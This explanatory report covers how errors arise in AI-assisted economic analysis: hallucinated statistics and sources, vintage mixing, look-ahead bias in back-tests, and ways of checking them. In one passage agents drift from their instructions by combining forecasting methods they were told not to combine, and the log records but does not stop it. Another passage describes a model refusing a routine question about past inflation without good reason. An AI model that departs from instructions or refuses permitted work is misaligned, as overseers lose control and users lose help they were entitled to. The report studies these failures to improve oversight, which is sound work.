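# Human oversight of AI in economic analysis: how errors arise, spread and are checked

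## What do economists use AI for, and what counts as an error?

Human oversight of AI in economic analysis is people checking the forecasts, statistics, briefings or entire empirical studies that a computer system has produced. It matters in central banks, finance ministries, research institutes and universities because other people act on what these institutions publish, and few of them could redo the calculations. For example, a committee sets an interest rate partly on an inflation forecast, and a ministry writes a budget around expected growth.

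Accounts differ on how much AI is used in this work. OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025) found that 61% of central banks surveyed said AI did not yet support their operations in any meaningful way. Most of those experimenting with it kept to low-risk tasks such as scanning market news and summarising reports. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), economics departments rated AI's impact on their work at an average of three out of five, nearly 50% above the scores for 2023 and 2024. Both results can be right, because the first survey covered operations and the second covered economic research. Some individuals have gone much further. Irwin's *AI economic research is getting really good* (2026) reports that the Harvard economist Jason Furman built Econvitals, a public site of data and analysis, largely with a language model.

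### Three kinds of system

A machine-learning forecasting model is a statistical model that learns a numerical relation between indicators, such as survey answers or card spending, and a target such as inflation. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters until its output fits past outcomes. The aim is accuracy on new data, with less emphasis on how the model reaches its predictions, according to *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) report for the G20. A common type, the random forest, combines many decision trees. Each tree learns from a different subset of the data and splits it repeatedly, each time by some characteristic.

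In March 2026 the BIS presented a newer design, the BIS Time-series Regression Oracle. A user feeds it, say, 20 years of inflation readings and it returns the next 12 months, with no fresh estimation for the country or variable at hand, as *BISTRO* (2026) explains. The underlying architecture, the transformer, is the one that language models use, but this model works on economic series and produces numbers. It can be badly wrong about inflation. It cannot cite a paper that does not exist. (The Czech National Bank also has a machine-learning model, for quarterly GDP, whose average error came within 0.01 percentage points of its economists' own, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026).)

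A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, which enables it to answer questions, write and code. *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking* (Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools that use language models to retrieve statistics. The International Monetary Fund's StatGPT takes data queries in ordinary language, and a tool at the Central Bank of Malaysia finds and plots series from internal and external databases. The Malaysian tool uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that it searches a chosen collection of sources and passes the results to the language model along with the question. This reduces but does not eliminate the risk of hallucination, in which the model outputs a false or unsupported statement as if it were fact.

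Economists also use language models for measurement. Researchers at the European Central Bank (ECB) have used them to score the tone of the bank's speeches, and confirmed a link between that tone and later changes in interest rates. Describing this work in November 2026, Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, cautioned that the results need careful validation because they depend on how the researcher words the question and on the model's training data (reported by Bentzien in *Lane*, 2026).

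An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as code, search and files. The ECB and the Bank of Thailand have tried modest versions for finding data. Araujo and colleagues describe how such a system handles a question about last year's inflation rate in Germany and Thailand. One component rewrites "last year" as 2024, another splits the question by country, and a third writes the database requests. Others can judge the result's quality and write the answer. A mistake at the first step, such as choosing the wrong year, would make the later components answer the wrong question even if they worked correctly.

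Agents are also used for more ambitious work, including econometrics. *MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, 2026) presents a framework for central bankers in which an off-the-shelf coding agent reads written workflows, a verified dictionary of standard model specifications and a tested reference library. The workflow in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) takes the data and code behind a published article, reruns the calculations, compares the results with the printed ones and sometimes proposes an extension. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which makes language models.) Agents that draft policy briefings are at an earlier stage. A SUERF policy brief based on a Bank of Italy paper discusses drafting, summarising and consistency checks as tasks they could automate.

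These categories overlap, since an agent can write and run its own forecasting model. The forecast is then subject to a language model's weaknesses, even though the output looks purely numerical.

### How economists make a forecast, and how they score it

An economic forecast normally passes through five stages, though not in strict order: data, model, conditioning assumptions, staff judgement and publication. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI and the Fed*, describe central bank analysis as a sequence in which people often return to earlier stages.

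A statistical office publishes second-quarter GDP in the third quarter and revises the figure as more complete data come in. A data vintage is the set of values available on a given date. Suppose an economist forecasts growth of 0.4%, and the office first publishes 0.3% but revises this to 0.5% a year later. The forecast was 0.1 percentage points too high against the first vintage and 0.1 percentage points too low against the second. Economists therefore have to state which vintage they used as the outcome when they report a forecast's accuracy. When they test a model on the past, they have to give it only the figures that were available at the time. The BIS model's workflow approximates this by carrying the last known value of each series forward until a new release appears.

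Official figures are published with a delay, so forecasters also produce nowcasts, which are estimates for the current quarter or the one that has just ended. Nowcasting models use dozens and sometimes hundreds of indicators that are available sooner, from purchasing managers' surveys to prices on retailers' websites.

A model turns the data into a projection. The simplest benchmark, the AR(1), predicts each value from the one before it, with forecasts gradually returning to the historical average. Forecasters then add conditioning assumptions, which are paths for variables that the model takes as given. With the BIS model, a user can fix the future oil price, see the resulting inflation forecast, and then try another price. If oil later costs twice as much as assumed, the inflation forecast will miss because the assumption was wrong.

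Staff then add their own judgement. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson cite research finding that a combination of models, timely data and expert judgement gives more reliable forecasts than any one alone. They also give the example of March 2020, when the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate to near zero, well beyond what the Taylor rule, a formula that links the rate to inflation and economic slack, would have prescribed. Policymakers could take the pandemic into account, which the formula had no term for. The last stage is publication, when the number reaches people who may not know its weak points.

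A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. Economists usually summarise a set of forecast errors with the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. If an inflation forecaster's four quarterly errors are 0.3, −0.1, 0.0 and 1.2 percentage points, the squares are 0.09, 0.01, 0 and 1.44. Their average is 0.385, so the RMSE is about 0.62 percentage points. Because squaring gives large errors more weight, most of this comes from the last quarter, and without it the RMSE would be 0.18.

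In real data too, a few quarters can account for most of the squared error. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) scores forecasts of annual GDP growth in the euro area from 2017 to 2025. The simple average of professional forecasters has an RMSE of 2.98 percentage points over all 36 quarters, but 1.12 without the four quarters of 2020. These figures imply that 2020 accounts for about 87% of the total squared error.

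### A miss is not yet a mistake

Professional forecasters failed to predict the pandemic in 2020, but nobody would conclude that they had made a coding mistake. Inflation in 2021 is a less extreme case. In March of that year, before the surge had shown up in the data, the AR(1) benchmark, the BIS model and the general-purpose model from which the BIS had developed it all projected that US inflation would converge towards 2%. By June the surge had begun to show up, but the AR(1) still projected a return to the average, because that is all its equation does. It was arguably a poor tool for such a moment, but it was working exactly as specified.

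In this report, *error* on its own means a defect in how a person or system produced a result, while *forecast error* means only the gap between forecast and outcome. An honest forecast, one that uses the information available on its date and the method and assumptions its author states, can still be far off. Reviewers face a problem at least as awkward when a defective forecast matches the outcome, either by luck or because the outcome had leaked into the model.

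Reviewers could in principle wait and judge a model by its long-run record, but macroeconomic records are short. The best forecasting rule in Shin's study had an RMSE 19% below that of the simple average over the 36 quarters. A test of whether the rule was really better gave a p-value of 0.127, meaning that a rule no better than the average would show an advantage at least that large about one time in eight. Nine years of data were therefore not enough to show, at the usual standard of significance, that the rule was better. A reviewer who has to decide this month must instead look at how the forecast was produced.

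### Five kinds of error

| Kind of error | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong or invented fact | A briefing cites a central bank working paper that does not exist. | The original source |
| A forecast contaminated by knowledge of the outcome | A language model with training text up to 2025 "forecasts" the inflation of 2022. | The dates of the training data |
| A coding or data-handling mistake | A script matches each quarter's wages with the following quarter's prices. | The code and the raw data |
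| A defensible but undisclosed choice of specification | An agent tries 200 versions of a regression and the paper shows the best one. | A record of everything tried |
| Reasoning that contradicts economics | A world forecast has every country running a trade surplus at once. | Economic theory |

The first kind of error occurs mainly in language models and agents built on them. A numerical model does not invent sources, but it processes a false input figure the same way as a true one.

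Contamination can affect both numerical models and language models. A numerical model is contaminated when its training sample includes the test period or when the tester supplies revised figures. A language model's training text may include newspapers and reports that give the outcome, and these are hard to remove. Shin assembled the data for his final test only after the agents had finished, but he still warns that the model may have memorized data that was missing from the agent's workspace.

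Coding and data mistakes long predate AI. Schwartz and colleagues ran their workflow on 4,452 replication packages, the files of data and code that accompany published articles, from five leading economics journals. The packages dated back as far as 2000, and the workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. A flag means only that a recomputed value differs from the printed one. The cause may be a typing slip, a misreading by the workflow, or a fault that alters a conclusion. Still, human work contains errors too, so the fair comparison for an AI system's error rate is the human rate.

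The fourth kind of error is the hardest to recognize. It comes from selecting among specifications, the sets of choices (sample, variables, method and controls) that define a study. A careful economist might defend each choice, but among hundreds of reasonable specifications, some will fit the past well by chance. Shin had agents run 661 experiments, in three separate searches, to find a better way of combining forecasts. Each search produced a rule that beat the simple average on the sample it used. On later data, two of the rules held up, but the third rule's RMSE went from 19% below the simple average's to 9% above it. A reader who saw only that rule and its first score could not have known that it would fail.

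Published results can also depend heavily on a single unit of data. Schwartz and colleagues tested 1,908 articles by removing one unit, and in 963 of them this changed a reported estimate by more than 100%.

Readers can sometimes spot the fifth kind of error from the result alone. One country's exports are another's imports, so trade balances must sum to zero across the world, apart from measurement gaps. A reader who knows this can reject the forecast in the table without checking the data. Most contradictions are less obvious, and some results that look like contradictions are new discoveries.

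### What "human oversight" can mean

Institutions use "human oversight" to mean at least four different practices. In the most demanding one, a person checks each output before anyone relies on it. Araujo and colleagues report that in central banks' supervision and payments projects, people often have to verify the accuracy of AI-generated answers, a practice known as "human-in-the-loop". This is practical for a tool that answers a few dozen questions a day, but not for a model that labels a million news articles.

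When the volume is large, people check samples, but a sample with no errors is less reassuring than it seems. If 2% of the labels in a large batch are wrong, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of finding no errors. Some institutions instead use a model to select what reviewers check. The BIS report to the G20 describes a procedure for cleaning statistical data in which a model flags suspicious entries, experts examine them, and the experts' verdicts are used to improve the model. This directs experts' time to where it is most likely to be useful, but they never see the errors that the model fails to flag.

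A third practice is to approve the method and accept its outputs without checking each one. Shin's protocol works largely this way. The researcher fixes the data, the scoring program and the written instructions, and the agent may edit only one script. A log records every attempt, and the researcher runs a final test once, on data the agent did not have. The protocol deals well with undisclosed searching but is weaker at enforcing plain-language instructions. Shin's agents were told not to combine the given method with others, but they were also encouraged to try more radical approaches if progress stalled. They gradually began combining methods anyway, and the log showed this but did not prevent it.

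The last possibility is to review only after publication, as replication studies do. This review can be very thorough because the code, the data and often the outcome are available by then. A correction three years later is still useful for an academic article, but it comes too late for an inflation forecast because the committee has already set the interest rate.

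## Why does a language model misstate a statistic or invent a source?

Language models misstate figures and invent sources because of how developers train them. In the first stage, pretraining, a developer adjusts the model's internal parameters until it predicts the next word, or part of a word, well across an enormous collection of text. In the second, post-training, the developer refines this base model so that it answers questions usefully. Neither stage gives the model a table of statistics to consult. If an economist asks for US unemployment in the second quarter of 1994, a model without search generates the number from word probabilities, as it does all its text.

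A language model can recall facts that appear thousands of times in its training text. It learns a figure that appears in only two working papers much less reliably, but its answer still has the right form: a percentage with one decimal place, about as large as such figures usually are.

Invented sources arise in the same way. The authors, year, title and journal in a reference can each be likely even when no such work exists. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. One answer had the right university, Carnegie Mellon, but was off by a year. The other two attributed the dissertation to Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007.

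Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how much such errors depend on the size of the model and on how much people have written about the topic. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50. An automated checker compared the resulting 8,913 references with bibliographic databases and scored each from 0 to 1. For 16 models of known size, they then fitted the curve

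quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. In straight-line versions of the fit, a tenfold larger model scored 0.22 to 0.24 higher in three of the four model families, while a tenfold larger literature added only about 0.08. A literature would therefore have to grow about a thousandfold to help as much as a model ten times the size. Larger models do invent fewer references, but a narrow topic remains riskier than a broad one.

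Language models also often fail to identify economics papers from a description. *EconCausal* (2025) gave 19 models without search the setting, cause and outcome studied in each of 68 working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, and asked them to name the paper. Models with private parameters correctly gave the title, an author and the journal in 22.7% of cases, and openly available models did so in 0.6%. The failure rates don't measure how often models invented a source, because an answer of "unknown" also counted as a failure.

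### Why training favours a guess

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, offer a statistical explanation. It starts from an easier task than writing, which is to sort statements into valid and false ones. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, and assume that the training text contains no errors at all. Any base model can do the sorting, because it gives every statement a probability: count a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Then test this sorter on a mixture, half of it valid statements from the training distribution and half false statements picked at random. The share it gets wrong sets a floor under the share of false statements that the model generates:

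generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. A birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. If both terms are negligible, a model that missorts 10% of statements will generate false ones at least 20% of the time.

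Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest when facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" applies Alan Turing's idea that if many facts in a sample turn up only once, many others probably did not turn up at all. It concludes that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

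Economic statistics are only partly arbitrary in this sense. Anyone who has read about the financial crisis can infer that US output fell in late 2008, but they can't work out the exact percentage from any pattern. We would therefore expect a model to get the business cycle roughly right but the figures for individual quarters wrong.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know", but according to Kalai and colleagues, the tests developers use to compare their models discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined score answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. Under such scoring, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction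 is nine points and the same guess earns an average of −6, so abstaining is better.

The first half of this argument is a proof, but the second is a diagnosis, and the paper reports no experiment in which developers changed the scoring and hallucinations fell. The proof also covers less than people sometimes claim. According to the paper, hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be little use for most questions.

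What the theory counts as true is a more awkward limitation for economists. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala treats any statement that the source distribution of documents can contain as a fact. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors, but its result on arbitrary facts assumes that each question has one correct answer, and it treats all errors as equally bad. But GDP growth for a quarter can have three official values within two months, and an answer off by 0.1 percentage points does less harm than one off by four points.

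A model can also decline to answer for a bad reason. In transcripts from *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), a user asks a GPT model whether it recalls UK food price inflation in February 2021. The model declines, citing a lack of real-time data, although a question about a past month doesn't require any.

### How well a model recalls the US economy

The most detailed test of recall for macroeconomic data is *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), by two economists at the Federal Reserve Board and a co-author at Carnegie Mellon. It tested one model, the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without access to search. The model's training data contain little or nothing after April 2024, its knowledge cutoff. The researchers asked it for quarterly values of four US series from the 1940s onwards, repeated each question ten times and averaged the answers.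 The table gives the root mean squared error against the fully revised data, in percentage points.

| Decade | GDP growth | Consumer price inflation | Unemployment rate | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 4.37 | 1.41 | 0.67 | 14.66 |
| 1950s | 3.68 | 1.46 | 0.36 | 13.45 |
| 1960s | 3.12 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 7.41 |
| 1970s | 3.54 | 1.19 | 0.27 | 7.59 |
| 1980s | 2.36 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 5.25 |
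| 1990s | 1.12 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 3.74 |
| 2000s | 1.28 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.77 |
| 2010s | 1.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 2.60 |

The model's estimates of unemployment in the 2010s are remarkably accurate for a system that cannot look anything up. Its estimates of GDP and industrial production, whose growth rates are annualised, are much worse. They track the business cycle but miss many of the quarterly swings. The model is more accurate for recent decades, perhaps partly because more text has been written about them. But the economy was also more volatile before the mid-1980s, so a method that always returned a smoothed version of history would show the same decline in errors.

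Accuracy fell again close to the cutoff. For most of the series, errors roughly doubled over the year before it, though the samples are small. News articles cover a statistic on the day it appears, but books and academic papers follow months or years later. The training text therefore contains little about the latest quarters, which are what policy briefings mostly deal with.

In early trials the model often gave a range or no answer, so the researchers rewrote the prompt to demand a single number every time. The study's results therefore show how accurate the model is when it has to answer, but give little evidence of how readily it would abstain. The results are also averages, which hide some of the noise that affects an analyst who asks only once. Single answers about GDP growth in the same quarter had a standard deviation of almost 0.8 percentage points. Setting the model's temperature,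 which controls randomness, to zero barely reduced the spread.

The errors were partly systematic. For 1980 to 2019, the researchers compared the model's GDP figures with both the first published value and the fully revised one. When the prompt asked for the revised value, the weighted average that best matched the answers put 0.59 on the revised value and 0.41 on the first. When it asked for the first value, the weights were 0.66 on the first and 0.34 on the revised one. The answers leaned towards the requested value but still mixed in the other, probably because much of the training text quotes a growth rate without making clear whether it is a first or revised figure.

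There is weaker evidence that the model also mixes neighbouring quarters. The prompt told it to ignore everything after the quarter in question. If it had done so, its errors should have been unrelated to the next quarter's surprise, meaning actual growth minus what professional forecasters had expected. Crane and colleagues found no relation in a simple comparison. But when they controlled for current and past growth and for the expected part of the next quarter's growth, a relation appeared in two periods, 1960–1989 and 1990–2024 without 2020. In the later period, a surprise of one percentage point went with an estimate about 0.16 points higher for the quarter before. The researchers call this preliminary evidence, which seems right because the result depends on the choice of controls.

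The last test concerned the dates on which statistics came out. For every day in a 60-week period from January 2014, the prompt told the model that it was 5 pm on that day and asked for the latest month with published data, for 13 monthly indicators in turn. The researchers flagged an indicator if more than half of the ten answers named a month whose figure was not yet out. No single indicator was flagged on more than 7% of days. But the mistakes fell on different days, and on 20.2% of days at least one indicator was wrong. Many of the slips look reasonable. The December 2014 jobs report came out unusually late, on 9 January 2015, and the model's answers had it out a week earlier, in line with the normal schedule. The opposite mistake, treating old data as the latest, was more common still. A prompt that asked the model to weigh both mistakes equally improved the answers for construction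 spending and worsened them for consumer prices. (Errors of this type matter most when researchers test a model's forecasts on past periods.)

These results are for a model released in mid-2024. Crane and colleagues already called it "somewhat outdated" in slides from June 2025, and nobody appears to have published a replication on newer models. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found more accurate recall of economic and financial data, a difference that Crane and colleagues attribute to the choice of model or prompt. Newer and larger models probably make smaller errors on these series, given the link between size and recall in the work on references. They may still mix vintages, though, because the ambiguity is in the text they learn from.

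### One quarter, two official growth rates

US growth in the third quarter of 2026 shows the effect such mixing can have. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, published an advance estimate of 3.4% at an annual rate on 29 October and a second estimate of 4.3% on 25 November. The newsletter Platypus Economics counted revisions at least this large in 32 of the previous 239 quarters, about 13%. A third estimate is due on 23 December, so the figure may change again (The Rio Times, *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%*, 2026).

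Text from before October 2026 contains neither number, so a model trained on it can only extrapolate. A later model's training text will contain both, in thousands of articles. If the model weights them equally, it will output 3.85%. With the weights from the Federal Reserve study, it would give about 3.93% to a user who wants the revised figure and 3.71% to one who wants the first. BEA had published none of these three figures for the quarter. If the model also smoothed across time, the second quarter's 2.2% growth would lower its answer further.

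A reviewer would have trouble spotting the invented 3.85% as wrong, because it seemed more plausible than the official 4.3%. Economists polled by Reuters had expected a revision to only 3.5%, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026).

The units are a separate trap. An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. Growth over the quarter itself follows from taking the fourth root:

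1.034^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 0.0084, or 0.84%

The revised figure is equivalent to quarterly growth of 1.06%, so the revision of 0.9 percentage points amounts to about 22 cents on every $100 of output. European statistical offices usually lead with the quarterly rate. A model that assembles a table of US and European growth from press releases can therefore put the annualized US rate of 3.4% next to a European quarterly rate of, say, 0.3%, when the comparable US figure is 0.84%. The sentence "US output rose 3.4% between the second and third quarters" is false, even though 3.4% is an official number. Growth of 3.4% in a single quarter would imply annual growth of about 14.3%.

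### What changes when the model looks the figure up

A model that can search sources can copy a figure instead of composing one. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. But they add that when a search returns nothing useful, a model trained under right-or-wrong scoring still has an incentive to guess.

A language model can misstate a statistic even when the question names the source. In an International Monetary Fund (IMF) experiment, researchers asked ChatGPT and other tools for a table of the G7 countries' growth rates from 2018 to 2025, 56 figures in all, taken from the latest *World Economic Outlook*. They entered the same request ten times in one conversation, according to Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog. In *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) concluded from their testing that such tools "frequently provide dangerously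 'reasonable' but incorrect figures". Writing in its magazine about the same kind of request, the IMF (2025) said most of the numbers were close but incorrect, which is arguably more dangerous than a wild error because readers are less likely to notice.

A British trial in 2025 had a similar outcome. The Census and GeoDemographics Group of the Market Research Society asked a range of chatbots a question about UK statistics, and Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial* reports that most answered wrongly or refused. One system gave the official figures on the first attempt, and another gave them when asked the same question a second time. A single question is weak evidence, and these products change quickly. Google's chatbot and its search agent gave different answers from each other in June and July but matched when the testers tried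 again in September. It is also hard to tell from a wrong figure whether the tool misread the source or never opened it.

The IMF's tool, StatGPT, uses a language model only to translate the user's request into a database query. The statistical agency's database then returns the published figure. Tebrake and colleagues say that this retrieves the exact figure "every time". That prevents the blended 3.85%, but the model can still query the wrong data.

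One way is to pick the wrong series. In slides on why statisticians need such a tool, Tebrake (2025), in *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, shows that a request for growth and inflation indicators for the G7 could lead to any of 20 sources, and then to a long list of differently defined series. US inflation at the end of November 2026 had at least five correct values, all of them in The Rio Times' report on BEA's releases:

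| Measure of US inflation | Value |
|---|---|
| Consumer spending prices, third quarter, annual rate | 2.1% |
| The same without food and energy | 2.5% |
| Prices of all domestic purchases, third quarter, annual rate | 2.7% |
| Consumer spending prices, October, change on a year earlier | 3.8% |
| The same without food and energy | 3.3% |

A model that answers "2.1%" and one that answers "3.8%" have both retrieved an official statistic, but they suggest different interest rate decisions.

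Seasonal adjustment causes a similar problem. Statistical offices publish many series twice, once raw and once with the usual calendar pattern removed. Raw retail sales fall every January after the Christmas peak. If a query selects the raw series, the figure it returns will be accurate, but a briefing based on it could wrongly report a collapse in spending.

A model can also use the wrong vintage of a statistic, even with a perfect search engine, because the October and November releases both remain online and both are official. Release labels are unreliable too. After the 2025 government shutdown, BEA replaced the advance and second estimates for that year's third quarter with a single "initial" estimate, so an instruction to use the second estimate for every quarter has no clear meaning for that one.

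That initial estimate, in BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025), was 4.3%, the same as the second estimate for the third quarter of 2026. (BEA later raised the 2025 figure to 4.4%.) Suppose a model drafting a note on 2026 finds CBS News' *U.S. GDP grew at a blistering 4.3% pace in the third quarter*, whose headline gives no year. The growth rate in the note will be right. But the article is about the third quarter of 2025, when exports rose at a rate of 8.8%, and exports fell in the same quarter of 2026. If the model also takes the export figure from the article, a checker who confirms only the growth rate will pass a note that says exports rose when they fell.

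A model can also cite the right document but misstate its contents. BEA attributed the upward revision to investment in 2026 largely to software, mainly because new data showed that software prices had been lower than statisticians first assumed, so the same spending bought more software. A plausible summary such as "Businesses spent more on software than first estimated" would misstate that explanation, and a link to BEA's release would make the error more convincing.

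Nobody seems to have measured how often models pick the wrong seasonal adjustment or cite an economic source that does not support the claim. The nearest evidence is about reading comprehension. In *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, Ganum and Atashbar (2026) gave GPT models the IMF's staff reports on member countries, asked questions about the reports, and compared the answers with those of human economists. On yes-or-no questions about the 2024 reports, the more advanced models matched the economists 76% to 81% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be the economists' mistakes rather than the models'.

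## Why do AI forecasts look better in back-tests than in real time?

Economists usually judge a forecasting method with a back-test. For example, they estimate the model on data up to the end of 2010, record its forecast for 2011, add a year of data and repeat. Most statistical models are quick to re-estimate, and the 2010 version contains nothing from 2011. A language model's developer trains it on text up to a knowledge cutoff and then leaves its parameters fixed, so an economist testing how it would have forecast 2011 has to use a model whose training text includes newspapers from 2011 and 2012. The usual workaround is to tell the model in the prompt not to use later information. If the outcome still affects the answer, the back-test suffers from look-ahead bias and shows an accuracy the model won't match when it forecasts a period that hasn't happened yet.

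*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a clear case of a model recalling a figure instead of forecasting it. In October 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to forecast US consumer price inflation over the next 12 months as if it were May 2021, using nothing published later. They repeated this for each day of May 2021. For May 2022, 17.5% of the answers were 8.6%, the same figure that newspapers reported at the time. The revised figure is 8.53%. Very few economists would have forecast such a number in May 2021, because US inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years.

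### Why accuracy proves nothing once the model has seen the outcome

Most back-tests contain no such giveaway. *The Memorization Problem* argues that in general no back-test can tell us how good a language model is at forecasting, if its training text included the outcomes. Let I(t) be the information available at date t and I(all) everything in the training text, and let θ stand for the parameters that training produces. The researcher wants

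forecast = f(question, θ(I(t)))

which is the answer of a model trained only on text up to date t. What the researcher gets is

forecast = f(question, θ(I(all)))

One model might infer a coming recession from 2007 data, while another can only recall that one happened. Both would output "recession" for 2008. If they also agree on every other date in the test, no statistic calculated from their records can distinguish them. Adding more past dates doesn't help. A bad record doesn't show a lack of skill either, because the model may have followed the instruction to ignore later events by imitating a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome.

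This contamination is in the model's parameters, so it can occur even when nobody has made the familiar mistake of including next quarter's data in the input. It therefore also affects tasks that don't look like forecasting. Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate the tone of a 2007 newspaper article on housing. A model trained on text up to 2007 might rate it optimistic, while one whose training text covers the 2008 crisis might rate it negative. *The Memorization Problem* suggests asking whether an analyst's answer would change if they knew what happened next. Listing the companies an article names passes this check, but picking out the important risks in it does not.

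The paper's evidence that models hold the outcomes comes from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a training cutoff of October 2023. Given only the name of a series and a date, it reproduced the level of the S&P 500 share index exactly on some days, and the unemployment rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers found no recall for dates after the cutoff. Less precise recall can also contaminate a back-test. A model that blends first and revised GDP figures, as the one in the Federal Reserve study did, still places the recessions in the right years. Measured recall is only a lower bound, because a differently worded prompt might bring out a figure that the model failed to produce.

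Newer models can be worse for such work. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* examined how GPT models responded to the recent inflation surge and found that models released later gave higher figures for perceived inflation. The researchers concluded that information about the surge had leaked into the later models and made them unfit for the exercise.

### Why instructions and masking fail

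To see whether a model obeys an instruction to ignore later data, the researchers behind *The Memorization Problem* asked GPT-4o whether US growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, a threshold that splits past quarters roughly in half. They told it to use nothing from after 2010. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of quarters after. No forecaster is right 98% of the time on a question like that. For quarters after the model's true cutoff, its accuracy was 40%, which is worse than tossing a coin. (That figure can't rest on more than about eight quarters, so it shows that the near-perfect accuracy had gone but not how well the model really forecasts.)

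Another approach is to mask the names, places, dates and numbers in a text so that the model cannot tell which company or period it is about. In one test, GPT-4o received a masked transcript of a conference call with investors that still mentioned production bottlenecks, a large order and a gain from changes in tax law. It correctly identified the company as Ethan Allen, an American furniture maker, and the period as the first quarter of 2018. Across many such transcripts, it named the company correctly in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and for Apple it also got the quarter and year right 93.2% of the time.

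Large technology companies are the easiest to identify, because so much has been written about them. *The Memorization Problem* also cites studies with results more favourable to masking, including one in which masked text predicted share returns about as well as the original. But even if the model fails to identify a company, it may still recognise the industry or the state of the economy. A researcher can also mask too much, in which case poor forecasts may be due to the loss of details that a forecaster would have needed.

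Masking is probably even less promising for macroeconomic data, because there are only a few dozen large economies. A series in which unemployment jumps from 4.4% to 14.7% in one month can only be the United States in April 2020.

### Two ways to test a back-test

Researchers can at least check whether a particular back-test is contaminated. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) starts from the idea that a model that really ignored everything after a certain date would give the same forecast whatever date the prompt gave as today's.

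1. Tell the model that today is 15 May 2005, and that it must use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002 except the statistics in the prompt. Those are the Federal Reserve's interest rate (3.0%), GDP growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%). Ask for the interest rate a year later.
2. Repeat the question many times, because the answers vary, and record their distribution.
3. Ask again with the same statistics and the same 2002 limit, but move today's date far beyond the model's release, to 2035 for example.
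4. Compare the two distributions.

If they differ, something the model learned about 2005 and 2006 has presumably entered the first set of forecasts, against the instruction.

The second test checks for a subtler problem, which Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. Even a model that didn't know the outcome would know a lot about the background to May 2005, such as what policymakers were saying and which policies governments had just announced. It has no such background for the months after its release. Its forecasts for 2005 could therefore be better than any it will produce in use, even if it made them without knowing the outcome. The test moves the knowledge limit forward to the date of the original forecast, May 2005 in the example, and again compares a real date with a fake one.

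None of the tested models passed either test, even with a strict prompt. This casts serious doubt on back-tests with those models and that prompt, but it doesn't show how much of the accuracy was false. When a model fails both tests, its failure on the second could come from look-ahead bias, context bias or both. Eliseev and Seleznev point out that passing would not prove a back-test was free of bias. Some differences may also be legitimate, because a forecaster whose knowledge ended in 2002 could reasonably expect interest rates to behave differently in 2035 than in 2005.

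A reviewer can't tell from a model's explanation whether a correct answer was a good forecast, a lucky one or a remembered outcome with an argument added. In one published example, Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, answered the 2005 question by arguing that growth was above trend and inflation above the Federal Reserve's comfort zone, so a quarter-point rise at each of eight meetings would take the rate to 5.0%. The response described this as based only on information up to May 2002. The reasoning is respectable, and the rate did stand at 5.0% on 15 May 2006.

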